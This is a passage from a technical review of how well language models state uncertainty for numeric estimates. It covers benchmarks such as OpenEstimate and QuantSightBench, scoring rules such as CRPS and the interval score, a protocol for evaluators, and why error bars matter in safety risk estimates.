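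error ratio = average absolute error of the model / average absolute error of the five-record baseline

The model's estimate is the mean of its distribution. A ratio below 1 means that this estimate is better than one made from five records.

Suppose adults in a subgroup weigh 90 kg on average, with a standard deviation of 20 kg. The average of five records has a standard error of 20/√5 = 8.9 kg, and its expected absolute error is about 7.1 kg. If the model says 86 kg, its error is 4 kg and the ratio is 0.56. Because the baseline's error shrinks with the square root of the number of records, the ratio converts to an equivalent sample size:

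equivalent records = 5 / (error ratio)²

A ratio of 0.56 is equivalent to about 16 records, a ratio of 1 to five, and a ratio of 2 to little more than one.

Most models' distributions had average errors no smaller than the baseline's, and some had much larger ones. Renda and colleagues summarise the distributions as about as useful as five records. Their usefulness depended heavily on the subject, as the results for o4-mini show. The table gives the share of statistics for which the model did better than the records. For the last column, Renda and colleagues updated the model's distribution with the same records and compared the result with an estimate from the records alone.

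| Data set | Records | Model alone was better | Model plus records was better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glassdoor | 5 | 37.0% | 71.4% |
| Glassdoor | 30 | 8.7% | 70.5% |
| PitchBook | 5 | 50.8% | 69.6% |
| PitchBook | 30 | 50.8% | 81.6% |
| NHANES | 5 | 74.3% | 70.4% |
| NHANES | 30 | 37.8% | 50.4% |

By this measure, the model was equivalent to between 10 and 20 records for health statistics and fewer than five for Glassdoor. On PitchBook, 30 records did no better against the model than five did. Funding is very uneven, so a few huge companies probably dominate the averages and even 30 records give a poor estimate.

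The share of wins and the error ratio can also give conflicting results. Renda and colleagues average the errors before dividing, so a statistic with large values, such as cholesterol in milligrams per decilitre, affects the ratio more than a proportion between 0 and 1 does. The share of wins counts every statistic equally but doesn't reflect the size of each error.

### Combining the model's estimate with data

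Updating a distribution with data tests the model's error bar as well as its estimate. If both the prior and the sample average are roughly normal, the combined estimate weights each by 1 over its squared uncertainty. In the example, suppose the model's prior is 86 ± 5 kg and the five records average 97 kg, with a standard error of 8.9 kg. The combined estimate is 88.6 kg, which is closer to the true 90 kg than either alone. If the prior were 86 ± 1 kg instead, the combined estimate would be 86.1 kg, because the overconfident prior would get almost all the weight.

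The combined estimate beat the records alone for at least half of the statistics in every row of the table, so o4-mini's distributions were usually wide enough to be useful. However, the records-only estimate uses no background knowledge, and better statistical methods are harder to beat. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) tests priors from language models on six regression problems with 20 data points each. A prior from a single company's model beat the best classical method on four of the six, which could easily happen by chance (p = 0.69). On one real data set, it made the error 25% larger.

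### How well calibrated the distributions were

Renda and colleagues score the whole distribution with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For each possible number, the CRPS compares the stated probability that the value is below that number with 1 if the true value is below it and 0 if it isn't, then adds up the squared differences. The score has the same units as the estimate. If the model states a single number with no uncertainty, the CRPS equals the absolute error.

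For an estimate of 86 kg and a true value of 90 kg, the CRPS is 2.4 kg if σ is 5 kg, 3.4 kg if σ is 1 kg, and 5.0 kg if σ is 20 kg. The CRPS penalty for overconfidence cannot exceed the error, while the logarithmic score's penalty has no such limit.

The next table shows each model's average CRPS divided by that of the five-record baseline. Lower is better.

| Model | Glassdoor | NHANES | PitchBook |
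|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 2.42 | 1.17 | 1.01 |
| o3-mini | 3.17 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.50 | 1.65 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 3.31 | 1.86 | 1.10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.56 | 2.76 | 1.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.56 | 19.17 | 2.74 |

Only one of the 18 values is below 1, and only slightly. Since the CRPS mixes accuracy with calibration, Renda and colleagues also checked calibration separately. They split each stated distribution into four equally likely parts, each of which should contain the true value a quarter of the time. For every model, too many true values fell in the lowest part, so the models tended to overestimate. On PitchBook, too many also fell in the highest part, so the distributions were too narrow.

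OpenEstimate then counted how many of the model's stated standard deviations were needed to cover 80% of the true values. For a calibrated normal distribution, the number is 1.28. On PitchBook, even the best models needed about three, so if their errors were normally distributed, those errors were about 2.3 times as large as the models stated. The models were also overconfident on NHANES. They were underconfident on Glassdoor, where their pay estimates were worse than the baseline but they stated enough uncertainty to allow for it.

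Stated confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. On NHANES, a model tended to make larger errors when it stated larger standard deviations, but this relationship was weak or unreliable on the other two data sets. Busch and colleagues found a similarly weak relationship when they asked newer models about molecules.

Renda and colleagues tried to improve the results for o4-mini and GPT-4o by changing the system prompt and the temperature or reasoning effort. They also asked for the distribution in two other ways, as five percentiles or as a mean and standard deviation. None of these changes made much difference.

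The reference values are averages over finite subgroups, so they are uncertain too. The scores don't account for this uncertainty, which makes the models look slightly more overconfident than they are. The effect is probably largest for statistics with three conditions, which tend to have the fewest records.

### Intervals and full distributions compared

Intervals are easy to request and score, and requesting them at several confidence levels can reveal that a model does not distinguish 90% from 99%. Requesting a full distribution would hide this fault. If a model states a normal distribution, for example, the 99% interval is always wider than the 90% one, even if the model would not have widened it when asked for each interval separately.

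However, a single interval does not show which value the model considers most likely. A model that states 10 to 1,000 might have a best estimate of 20 or 500. FermiEval's prompt did not ask for a best estimate, so its results separate bad estimates from bad error bars less cleanly than OpenEstimate's error ratio does. Evaluators also have to assume a shape for the distribution before they can combine an interval with new data.

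A model limited to normal, log-normal and beta distributions can't express a belief that there are two likely values far apart. It also has to convert its beliefs into parameters, and the score doesn't distinguish a conversion error from a bad estimate. For example, the parameter μ of a log-normal distribution is a logarithm, and OpenEstimate's prompt includes a warning that writing μ = 30 to mean 30 dollars gives a median of about 10 trillion dollars.

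The wording of the request matters in both formats. Epstein and colleagues asked for a "confidence interval", but explain that they wanted the range the model considers probable. Hobor and colleagues used the same term in questions about survey data. A model could reasonably take this to mean the survey's sampling error, which for a 40% share among 5,000 people is only about 1.4 percentage points either way. Its interval would then be far too narrow to reflect its own uncertainty. An evaluator can avoid this by asking for a range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value, given what the model knows.

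### Results from 2026

No one seems to have published a rerun of FermiEval or OpenEstimate on models released in 2026. The closest follow-up, by Hobor and colleagues, was published in April but used models from 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked 400 questions about personality traits, health and pay, drawn from four data sources, two of which OpenEstimate also uses. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time.

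Larger models did better, with 42.6% coverage for Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning effort produced wider intervals, but did not consistently improve coverage or accuracy. In the heating experiment, by contrast, more reasoning raised the coverage of Opus 5.5 from 62% to 97%. The agent in that test could use the extra reasoning to find flaws in data it already had, but reasoning cannot recover a statistic that the model never learned.

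The models also consistently underestimated percentages on health questions, giving a median of 18.0% when the true median was 40.3%. They seem to fall back on low percentages when unsure. Web search did not help in a small experiment with four models, and it increased the median error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 140% and that of Gemini 3 Pro by 77%.

Hobor and colleagues also used conformal adjustment, but their version can widen the intervals of uncertain answers more than those of confident ones. They divided each calibration error by the width of the stated interval, found the multiplier q that gives the required coverage, and set the new interval to the estimate plus or minus q times the old width. Coverage rose to near 95% for most combinations of model and data set.

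The multiplier q was typically between 2 and 5. The formula adds q old widths on each side of an interval, so it adds 4 to 10 old widths in total. Hobor and colleagues instead conclude that the intervals had to become 2 to 5 times as wide. They also recommend at least 15 calibration questions per group, but a 95% guarantee requires at least 19, because the position k must not exceed the number of questions.

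*Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh, Kurapath and Melkote, 2026) asked eight models to predict how well four algorithms would work out cause and effect from data, then compared the predicted ranges with the averages of 100 real runs. The ranges from Claude Opus 4.6, the only model from 2026, contained the average 39.4% of the time, compared with 15.4% for GPT-5.2 and 36.5% for ranges drawn at random.

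The ranges were 8 to 27 times as wide as the statistical uncertainty of the real averages. Venkatesh and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' beliefs were wrong, not merely too narrow. But a model that has never run the algorithms should be much less certain than someone who has run them 100 times, so the ranges may still have been too narrow given what the models knew. The models gave wider ranges for newly created data sets, which cannot have been in their training data, but average coverage there still fell from 17.7% to 11.7%.

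A smaller test, described in the LessWrong forum post *Testing whether LLMs know what they don't know*, used still newer models. An independent evaluator asked six models for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the number of members in groups of birds. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had the smallest errors, but the evaluator estimates that telling these two apart would take more than 3,000 questions, far more than the test had. The test also includes a check that needs no reference values. A genus belongs to a family and a family to an order, so the estimates should never shrink from genus to family to order, but some of the weaker models' estimates did.

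Having data does not guarantee good intervals either. In *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark in which twelve models analyse data to estimate causes and effects, 39% of the 95% intervals contained the true value. GPT-6 Astra reached 94% in Weston and colleagues' missing-physics tasks, where it could choose its own experiments. Results lie in between when models make forecasts and can search for information first. The best coverage in *QuantSightBench* (2026) was 79.1% for 90% intervals.

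## QuantSightBench: forecasts of future quantities

Questions about future quantities, such as next year's silver production, test a model's error bars without secret data or a simulation, because the model can't have memorised the answers. The events must happen after the model's training data end, and the model must not be able to search for the outcomes. *QuantSightBench*, which Jeremy Qin and Maksym Andriushchenko released in April 2026, contains 1,000 such questions. All 11 models they tested were overconfident, even when the models could search the news first.

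### Keeping the answers out of reach

The safest method is to ask about events that have not happened yet. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI benchmarks, points out that training data can't contaminate such a test. But the results take months to arrive, so Qin and Andriushchenko instead used events from September 2025 to January 2026 and tested only models whose documented knowledge ends before September 2025. The background articles date from January to August 2025.

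The cutoff has to be real, because a model can't reliably ignore what it knows. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of research by the forecasting platform Metaculus, cites an experiment in which models pretended not to know the outcomes. The experiment found a 52% gap in the Brier score, the squared error of a stated probability.

An automated pipeline wrote the questions from news articles. About 26% concern business, finance and technology, 19% politics, and 12% infrastructure and transport. The rest cover culture, crime, sports, science and education. A filter was supposed to remove questions that a model could answer from known facts, but two of the three examples in the paper suggest that it missed some. One asks how much climate finance developed countries have agreed to provide each year by 2035, a figure governments had set at $300 billion in November 2024. The other asks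 how many deaths officials had confirmed by October 2025 from an Air India crash in June. Three examples are too few to show how common this is, but easy questions like these would make the models look better calibrated than they are.

### Settings and scores

Each model answered in three settings: with only the question, with some background information added, and with unlimited searches of about 320,000 news articles. Each model was prompted to give a median and the lower and upper ends of a 90% interval.

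Qin and Andriushchenko report coverage and the interval score. They compute the score on logarithms, as in the heating experiment, with a penalty factor of 20 for the 90% intervals. The answer to one question, about the 2025 silver supply deficit, is 117.6 million ounces. With natural logarithms, an interval of 100 to 150 million ounces would score 0.41, and an interval of 130 to 170 million, which misses the answer, would score 2.3.

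### Coverage well below 90%

The table shows results with search for eight of the 11 models. The last column gives the ratio of each model's typical error to the typical error its intervals imply, calculated from coverage assuming normally distributed errors.

| Model | Coverage | Typical error ÷ stated error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% | 1.3 |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% | 1.4 |
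| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% | 1.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% | 1.9 |

The best models were therefore about as overconfident as the physicists in Henrion and Fischhoff's historical data. But the conversion probably understates the models' overconfidence, because their misses were large. GPT-5.4 had an average interval score of 7.3. If the upper ends of its intervals were typically 2.7 times the lower ends, the answers it missed were outside the interval by a factor of about 3.6 on average. A few enormous misses could account for much of that average.

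GPT-5.1 had a better interval score than GPT-5.4 despite slightly lower coverage. Sonnet 4.5 had a poor score, which Qin and Andriushchenko attribute to wide intervals that still missed. Narrow intervals that missed by a lot would also produce a poor score, and only the average width can distinguish the two cases.

Unlike the models in FermiEval, three models in QuantSightBench widened their intervals when the prompt asked for 95% confidence instead of 80%. They didn't widen them enough, and the shortfall was larger at higher levels. When the prompt named no level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2%. This drop isn't evidence of worse calibration, since a model that is free to choose its level might reasonably give a 70% range.

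### Searching the news

Qin and Andriushchenko report that background information generally improved the intervals and that search improved them further, mostly for weaker models such as GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2. They suggest that these models mainly lacked information.

Two stronger models had slightly lower coverage with search. GPT-5.1's coverage was 76.0% to 78.4% with background information alone, depending on how much it reasoned, and 74.6% with search. Sonnet 4.5's was 69.9% to 72.7% with background information alone and 68.0% with search. The comparison is rough because the amount of reasoning may have differed between the settings. Coverage may be lower with search because a model that finds a recent figure narrows its interval too much around it.

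Coverage was about 86% on questions where a model stopped after one round of searching and 65% where it took five. More searching probably didn't cause the lower coverage, since models are likely to keep searching when a question is hard. But the number of rounds is known before the event, so a developer could use it to decide which intervals to widen.

More reasoning helped some models. Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65.4% at low reasoning effort to 72.6% at high effort, while GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort.

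### Averaging over quantities of different sizes

An average of ordinary errors is almost meaningless if the quantities range from an unemployment rate to a count of cars. Suppose two models answer three questions:

| Question | True value | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate (%) | 4 | 8 | 4.2 |
| Deaths in an accident | 260 | 520 | 273 |
| Cars delivered | 400,000 | 420,000 | 440,000 |
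| **Average absolute error** | | 6,755 | 13,338 |
| **Average relative error** | | 68% | 6.7% |
| **Average logarithmic error** | | 0.48 | 0.064 |

Model A is wrong by a factor of two on the first two questions, but its average absolute error is half that of model B because only the car deliveries have much effect on the average. The ranking also depends on the units. If the question asked for deliveries in thousands, model B would have the lower average error, at 18 versus 95 for model A.

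Relative errors, which divide each error by the true value, make errors in different units comparable but favour low guesses. If the true value is 1,000, a guess of 10 has a relative error of 99%, while a guess of 100,000 has one of 9,900%. Both guesses are wrong by a factor of 100, so they count equally on a logarithmic scale.

The same applies to intervals. An interval of 200 to 300 deaths and one of 300,000 to 450,000 cars both have a logarithmic width of 0.41, although the second is 1,500 times as wide on the ordinary scale. Scores that keep the units, such as the interval score and the CRPS, therefore need adjustment before an evaluator averages them.

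Logarithms don't work for quantities that can be zero or negative, such as economic growth. Even a sensible forecast of "0 to 3 strikes" has infinite width on a log scale. For such questions, an evaluator can instead divide each score by a simple baseline's score, as OpenEstimate does.

### Very large and very small answers

Coverage fell steadily as the true value grew. It was above 80% for most models when the answer was between 1 and 10. When the answer was above 100,000, it was below 65% for most models and below 50% for several. Interval scores were worse (higher) at both extremes. They exceeded 10 for most models on the largest quantities and reached 23.7 for Gemini 3 Pro. Several models' scores were also higher for answers between 0 and 1, perhaps because these are often proportions.

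Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models have a poor sense of scale. Unit errors could contribute, since news articles often give large numbers in thousands or millions. An answer wrong by a factor of 1,000 receives a penalty of about 138 points, so one such error in every hundred questions would add 1.4 to the average score.

Part of the decline in coverage may come from grouping the questions by their true values. Suppose a model gives the interval 1,000 to 100,000 for each of 100 questions, and five answers are above 100,000. Coverage among those five is then 0%, even if the intervals are calibrated. Grouping by the model's median, which the prompt already requests, would avoid this artefact.

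### Growth that stops

More capable models don't always make better numeric forecasts. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked up to 30 models to forecast series such as epidemics, in which growth accelerates and then may suddenly end. The models gave five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th. Merrill and colleagues scored these forecasts with the CRPS and calculated the rank correlation between forecast quality and general capability, which is positive when more capable models forecast better.

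| Series | Horizon | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated strategy game | Shortest | +0.67 |
| Simulated strategy game | Longest | −0.42 |
| US measles cases, 1928–1962 | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| US measles cases, 1928–1962 | 20 weeks | −0.41 |
| US house prices from the end of 2005 | 36 months | −0.67 |
| Simulated epidemics | 210 steps | −0.62 |
| Simulated steady growth with a sudden drop | 210 steps | +0.61 |

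The last two rows suggest that the problem arises when accelerating growth ends suddenly. More capable models raised their 90th percentile to follow the growth but left the 10th percentile about where it was. When growth stopped, the outcome was far below the upper part of their distributions. In a forecast of Brazilian hyperinflation, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilise prices, then gave a median about seven million times too high, which is an error of 15.8 even on a natural logarithmic scale.

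Most of the models could do little reasoning in the tests on real data. Merrill and colleagues chose most of the real series because their growth had ended, but the measles data include every usable season. Telling the models what a series was helped in some cases. For COVID-19, the correlation rose from −0.49 to +0.39, but for hyperinflation it did not change.

### Misses with a shared cause

The house price test covered 19 US cities, but their prices fell in the same national crash. A model that failed to predict the crash would be wrong about most of the cities, and those errors together are closer to one piece of evidence than to 19. News forecasts have the same problem, because a jump in the price of silver can change the answers to questions about silver, mining profits and jewellery sales.

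A standard approximation gives the number of independent questions that N related ones are worth. If the questions come in groups of m and the misses within a group have a correlation ρ, then

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.2 within groups of 20, 1,000 questions are equivalent to about 208 independent questions. A calibrated model's coverage would then usually fall between 86% and 94%, instead of between 88% and 92%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 79.1% would still be clearly too low. The correlation of 0.2 is a guess, and the paper does not estimate it.

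A cause that affects every question is worse, because adding more questions from the same period cannot average it out. Suppose a forecaster's 90% intervals contain the answer 95% of the time in nine calm quarters and 45% of the time in a tenth, when a financial crisis begins. Average coverage is 90%, so the forecaster is calibrated over the long run. But they would look slightly too cautious if tested in a calm quarter and badly overconfident if tested in the crisis. Conformal adjustment based on calm quarters would not prevent the low coverage in the crisis.

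QuantSightBench covers five months and tests every model on the same events, so its 11 results are not independent evidence of overconfidence. Repeating the test over several periods and reporting coverage for each would fix this.

### Comparison with human forecasters

*QuantSightBench* has no human baseline. The closest comparison on numeric questions comes from tournaments on Metaculus, which pit AI forecasting bots against "Pros", people whom the platform selects for their track record. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a tournament from January to April 2026 in which ten Pros and the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions. Metaculus combined each group's forecasts and calculated

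score = 100 × ln(probability the bots gave to the outcome / probability the Pros gave to it)

This is the difference between two logarithmic scores, and a negative value means the Pros did better. If the bots gave 78% to an event that happened and the Pros gave 80%, the bots' score is −2.5.

Over all questions, the bots averaged −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. On numeric questions, their score rose from −23.2 to +3.47, which put them slightly ahead of the Pros. But the new numeric score comes from only 21 questions, and Metaculus warns against giving it much credence.

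The numeric scores also have two weaknesses. Metaculus rejects forecasts that give almost no probability to its allowed range, so the scores don't penalize bots' worst answers. Some bots also put all their probability on whole numbers, the exploit that Gneiting and Raftery described. Metaculus now converts questions with whole-number answers to a format that removes this advantage.

The bots were still about level with the Pros in the next tournament. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports an average score of −0.26, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot, compared with nine in spring. Neither tournament shows whether the bots' error bars were the right size, because a bot can also win with a more accurate central estimate.

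Most other claims about human-level AI forecasting rest on yes-or-no questions. The best known is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional forecasting record. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that parity here means the two groups are statistically indistinguishable. Good Judgment disputes the claim in *Not So Fast*, but it has its own interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

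Even if the claim is right, it may not carry over to numeric forecasts. Merrill and colleagues turned their models' distributions into yes-or-no forecasts by asking whether the value would exceed a single threshold. The more capable models did better by that measure, even though the same distributions had worse CRPS values. A forecast can be on the right side of a threshold and still have an upper end that is far too high.

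Ordinary people are a weaker standard of comparison. In a pilot for *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), the benchmark behind the strategy-game results, ten participants forecast 24 numeric quantities by spreading probability over five ranges. Their normalised CRPS averaged 0.171, or 0.154 when the researchers pooled their answers. A forecast that gave every range the same probability scored 0.152, so the participants did no better than someone who knew nothing about the game.

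## Choosing and using a score in safety and capability evaluations

The benchmarks described so far use several different scores, and the choice of score can change which of two models looks better. Test design matters as much, because a model can do well on a sound score if it knew the answers or skipped the hard questions.

### One set of answers, five scores

Suppose three models answer the same questions. The reference values are exact, and each model's errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The models are equally accurate and differ only in the σ they state. One states the correct value of 1, another states 0.5 and the third states 3. The table gives each model's average result over many questions. The logarithmic score omits its constant term, and lower is better in the last three columns.

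| Stated σ | E_n pass rate | Mean squared z | Logarithmic score | 95% interval score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1 | 0.50 | 4.7 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 68% | 4 | 1.31 | 8.9 | 0.61 |
| 3 | about 100% | 0.11 | 1.15 | 11.8 | 0.83 |

The model that inflates its uncertainty has the higher E_n pass rate, since it would fail only about two answers in a billion. The mean squared z detects both faults, but it is not a penalty, so it does not show which is worse.

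The logarithmic score, the interval score and the CRPS are all proper, and all three rank the honest model first, but they disagree about the other two. The logarithmic score ranks the overconfident model last, while the interval score and the CRPS rank the inflated one last. This is because the penalty for a wide error bar grows with ln σ in the logarithmic score and roughly in proportion to σ in the other two. The logarithmic score penalizes halving σ as much as overstating it by a factor of about 3.5. That factor is 2.3 for the interval score and 1.7 for the CRPS.

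A proper score also mixes calibration with accuracy. A fourth model might have errors with a standard deviation of 2 and correctly state an uncertainty of 2. Its pass rate is 95% and its mean squared z is 1, the same as the first model's. Its logarithmic score of 1.19 and interval score of 9.4 are both between those of the two models that misstate their uncertainty, and its CRPS of 1.13 is the worst of the four. An evaluator who saw only one of these three scores could not tell a well-calibrated but inaccurate model from an accurate one with misstated uncertainty.

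### Matching the score to the decision

The best score depends on how a wrong error bar would harm the people who use the estimate. If they will act on the ends of a range, for example by building in a safety margin, the interval score works well because the interval level sets the trade-off between width and misses. The penalty factor for misses is 40 for a 95% interval and 10 for an 80% interval.

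In safety work, the two ends rarely matter equally. Underestimating a dangerous capability is usually worse than overestimating it. The interval score splits into one penalty for each end, so an evaluator can report the two separately. For the upper end u of a 95% interval and a true value y, the penalty is

u − y if y is below u, or 39 × (y − u) if y is above u

The lower end has the same penalty with the directions reversed, and the two penalties add up to the interval score. Each penalty is a proper score for its own end of the interval.

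Suppose two forecasters give 95% intervals for the best score that any AI model will reach on a test of hazardous knowledge, and the answer turns out to be 60. One gave 20 to 50 and the other gave 70 to 100. Both have an interval score of 430, but the penalty for the upper end is 390 for the first forecaster, whose range was falsely reassuring, and 40 for the second.

The logarithmic score suits uses that depend on the whole distribution, such as estimating the probability of an extreme outcome, but it is sensitive to a single estimate that is far off. The interval score and the CRPS are safer for small tests and for reference values that may contain errors. A pass mark such as E_n is useful for judging a single result if there is also a limit on the size of the error, so that a result cannot pass just because its error bar is wide.

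### A protocol for scoring stated uncertainties

An evaluator should settle the following points before running any model.

1. **Fix the request.** Ask for a best estimate and a central 95% interval, meaning a range with a 2.5% probability that the true value lies below it and 2.5% that it lies above. Name the unit. If models may choose their own level, their intervals are not comparable, since a 95% interval is 1.19 times as wide as a 90% one for the same normal distribution. Asking for 50% intervals on a sample of the questions shows whether a model adjusts its intervals to the level at all.

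2. **Hide the reference values.** Simulated data, unpublished measurements and future events all work. If only published values are available, score the questions that the model may have memorised separately. If a reference is less certain than the model claims to be, return "inconclusive" for that question instead of a pass.

3. **Include control tasks.** These are tasks in which nothing is wrong, as in the heating experiment, or the true effect is zero. They expose needlessly wide intervals.

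4. **Count missing answers.** For coverage, a missing answer is a miss. For the interval score, it can count as a fixed interval that spans all plausible values. Suppose an agent answers 90 of 100 tasks. If its answers average 0.05 and the fixed interval scores 1.7, the average over all tasks is 0.215, more than four times as high.

5. **Test several effort settings, and repeat the runs.** A result at one setting describes only that setting, as Claude Opus 5.5's results on flawed simulators showed. Give the limit on tokens or time as well, since an agent may fail to answer merely because it ran out.

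6. **Group the results.** Useful groups are the difficulty of the task, its length and the size of the model's own estimate. Grouping by the true value can make a calibrated model look bad.

7. **Publish the typical error, the coverage and a proper score together.** Give the proper score with and without its worst question.

Scores are worth grouping by task length because agents can be well calibrated early in a task and overconfident later. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) measured the confidence of agents based on four models, in tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents stated probabilities of success rather than error bars. Averaging over all the steps hid overconfidence that appeared only late, and the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

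They also show that correct confidence at each step does not ensure correct confidence in the whole task, because errors at different steps are related. The same problem affects error bars. Suppose an agent adds up ten costs, each with a standard uncertainty of 1. The uncertainty of the total is 3.2 if the ten errors are independent, but 10 if they all come from the same wrong assumption. An agent that wrongly treats the errors as independent could therefore understate the uncertainty of the total by a factor of about three, even if all ten error bars are correct.

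### How many questions a test needs

For n independent, normally distributed errors from a calibrated model, the mean squared z has a standard error of

√(2/n)

This is 0.45 for ten estimates, 0.14 for a hundred and 0.045 for a thousand. The next table shows how many estimates an evaluator needs for an 80% chance of detecting overconfidence, using a test that wrongly flags a calibrated model at most 5% of the time.

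| Typical error ÷ stated σ | Expected mean squared z | Estimates needed | Expected coverage of 95% intervals | Estimates needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.21 | 420 | 92.5% | 700 |
| 1.25 | 1.56 | 75 | 88% | 125 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 22 | 81% | 35 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 67% | 12 |

Coverage needs about 1.6 times as many estimates because it doesn't measure the size of each error. A small test can catch an agent whose errors are twice as large as it states, but confirming error bars to within 10% takes hundreds of questions. The nine pulls from the collider study could have revealed only severe overconfidence.

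Heavy tails increase the number of estimates an evaluator needs. The standard error of the mean squared z is √((κ − 1)/n), where κ is the kurtosis of z, which is 3 for a normal distribution. For a Student-t distribution with 6 degrees of freedom, κ is 6, so an evaluator needs 2.5 times as many estimates as with a normal distribution for the same precision. With 4 degrees of freedom or fewer, κ is infinite and the formula no longer works, so coverage is the more dependable check.

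Here n is the number of independent questions. Three runs of an agent on the same 40 tasks give 120 intervals, but if the agent makes the same mistake each time, they give little more information than 40 would. An evaluator can allow for this by bootstrapping whole tasks, with all their runs, instead of single answers. Two models being compared should answer the same questions, so that question difficulty cancels out of the difference between their scores.

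### Where models' error bars enter safety work

AI agents increasingly run experiments whose results inform safety decisions. Suppose an agent tests a change to a model's training and reports that it lowers the rate of harmful answers by 3 percentage points, with a standard uncertainty of 1. If the change has no effect and the stated uncertainty is correct, a result this good should occur by chance about once in 740 tests. But if the agent's typical error is twice what it states, such a result will occur about once in 15. A team that tested 50 useless changes would then expect about three false successes instead of almost none.

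A developer might also ask a model to forecast when an AI system will reach some capability threshold, or how well the next model will do on a test, and plan safeguards accordingly. The upper end of the forecast range matters most here, and more capable models got that end wrong when forecasting quantities whose growth suddenly stopped.

Quantitative risk models multiply estimates together, which compounds errors in the error bars. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% of them rely on the share of responses that pass or fail. Most give this share without any uncertainty. The review recommends methods from safety engineering, which estimate both the probability and the severity of harm. As a step towards this, it proposes multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by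 the share of real queries that are of that kind:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

For Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, the refusal rate was 0.806 for violence and extremism, which made up 0.79% of real queries, and 0.848 for sexual content, which made up 5.93%. Multiplying each category's share of queries by one minus its refusal rate gives about 0.15% for violence and extremism and 0.90% for sexual content. The paper instead reports 1.15% and 0.12%, which do not follow from its inputs and reverse the order of the two categories.

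A risk model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon needs numbers that nobody has measured, such as how many people will try and how often they will succeed, and an analyst could ask an AI model for them. Suppose the AI model estimates three independent quantities to be multiplied together, and gives each estimate a 95% probability of being right to within a factor of 2. Variances add on a logarithmic scale, so the product should be right to within a factor of 3.3 with the same probability. If the AI model's errors on that scale are twice as large as it states, the product is right only to within a factor of 11.

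The change is greatest in the tail. If the stated uncertainties are correct, the chance that the true risk is more than ten times the central estimate is about 1 in 12,000. If the errors are twice as large as stated, the chance is about 1 in 33. The average risk also rises to 1.8 times what the stated uncertainties imply, although the central estimate is the same. An overconfident model would therefore make a risk look smaller than it is, even if its best guesses were unbiased.

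Despite these uses, developers' system cards from 2026 and reports from AI safety institutes do not seem to score models' error bars, though some cards run to more than 200 pages, so there may be exceptions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a chapter on honesty and hallucinations. Its headings cover false factual claims, honesty under pressure (the MASK test), bias towards the model's own work and copied answers, but not intervals or error bars.

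Developers publish related figures. According to The Next Web (2026), OpenAI reports that the hallucination rate of GPT-6 Astra is 4.2%, down from 12.2%. This rate counts false statements, so it does not measure whether a model's error bars are the right size when its numbers are slightly wrong. A developer could add a table of coverage and interval scores with little extra work, because many scientific benchmarks already have numerical answers.

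### Agents' estimates of their own stability

When nobody has a reference value, an evaluator may be tempted to ask the agent how far to trust its result. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* by giving GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding agent, eleven data sets, each with a yes-or-no research question. One question was whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

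The researchers ran the agent 100 times on each real data set and 100 times on a version with its columns shuffled independently, which destroys every relationship between them. Within each group of runs, they also varied details that should not affect a competent analyst, by adding irrelevant columns, renaming the columns, or opening the question with a hint that the answer was yes or no.

A positive conclusion required an average answer clearly above 50 on the real data and an overlap of less than 20% between the answers on the real and shuffled data. Five data sets met both conditions and five met neither. The eleventh, on Californian schools, had an average of 55.8 but an overlap of 28%, so the agent's mildly positive answers were hard to distinguish from its answers on the shuffled data. A single run could still produce a positive answer for any of the eleven.

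Next, a supervising agent reviewed the answers and code. For each run, it estimated how many of 100 repeats, with slightly different but reasonable choices, would give a more positive answer. Rewolinski and colleagues found that the rank correlation between these estimates and the actual share was 0.34 on the real data and 0.18 on the shuffled data. Most estimates lay between 30 and 70, and the paper calls the estimates "nearly uninformative".

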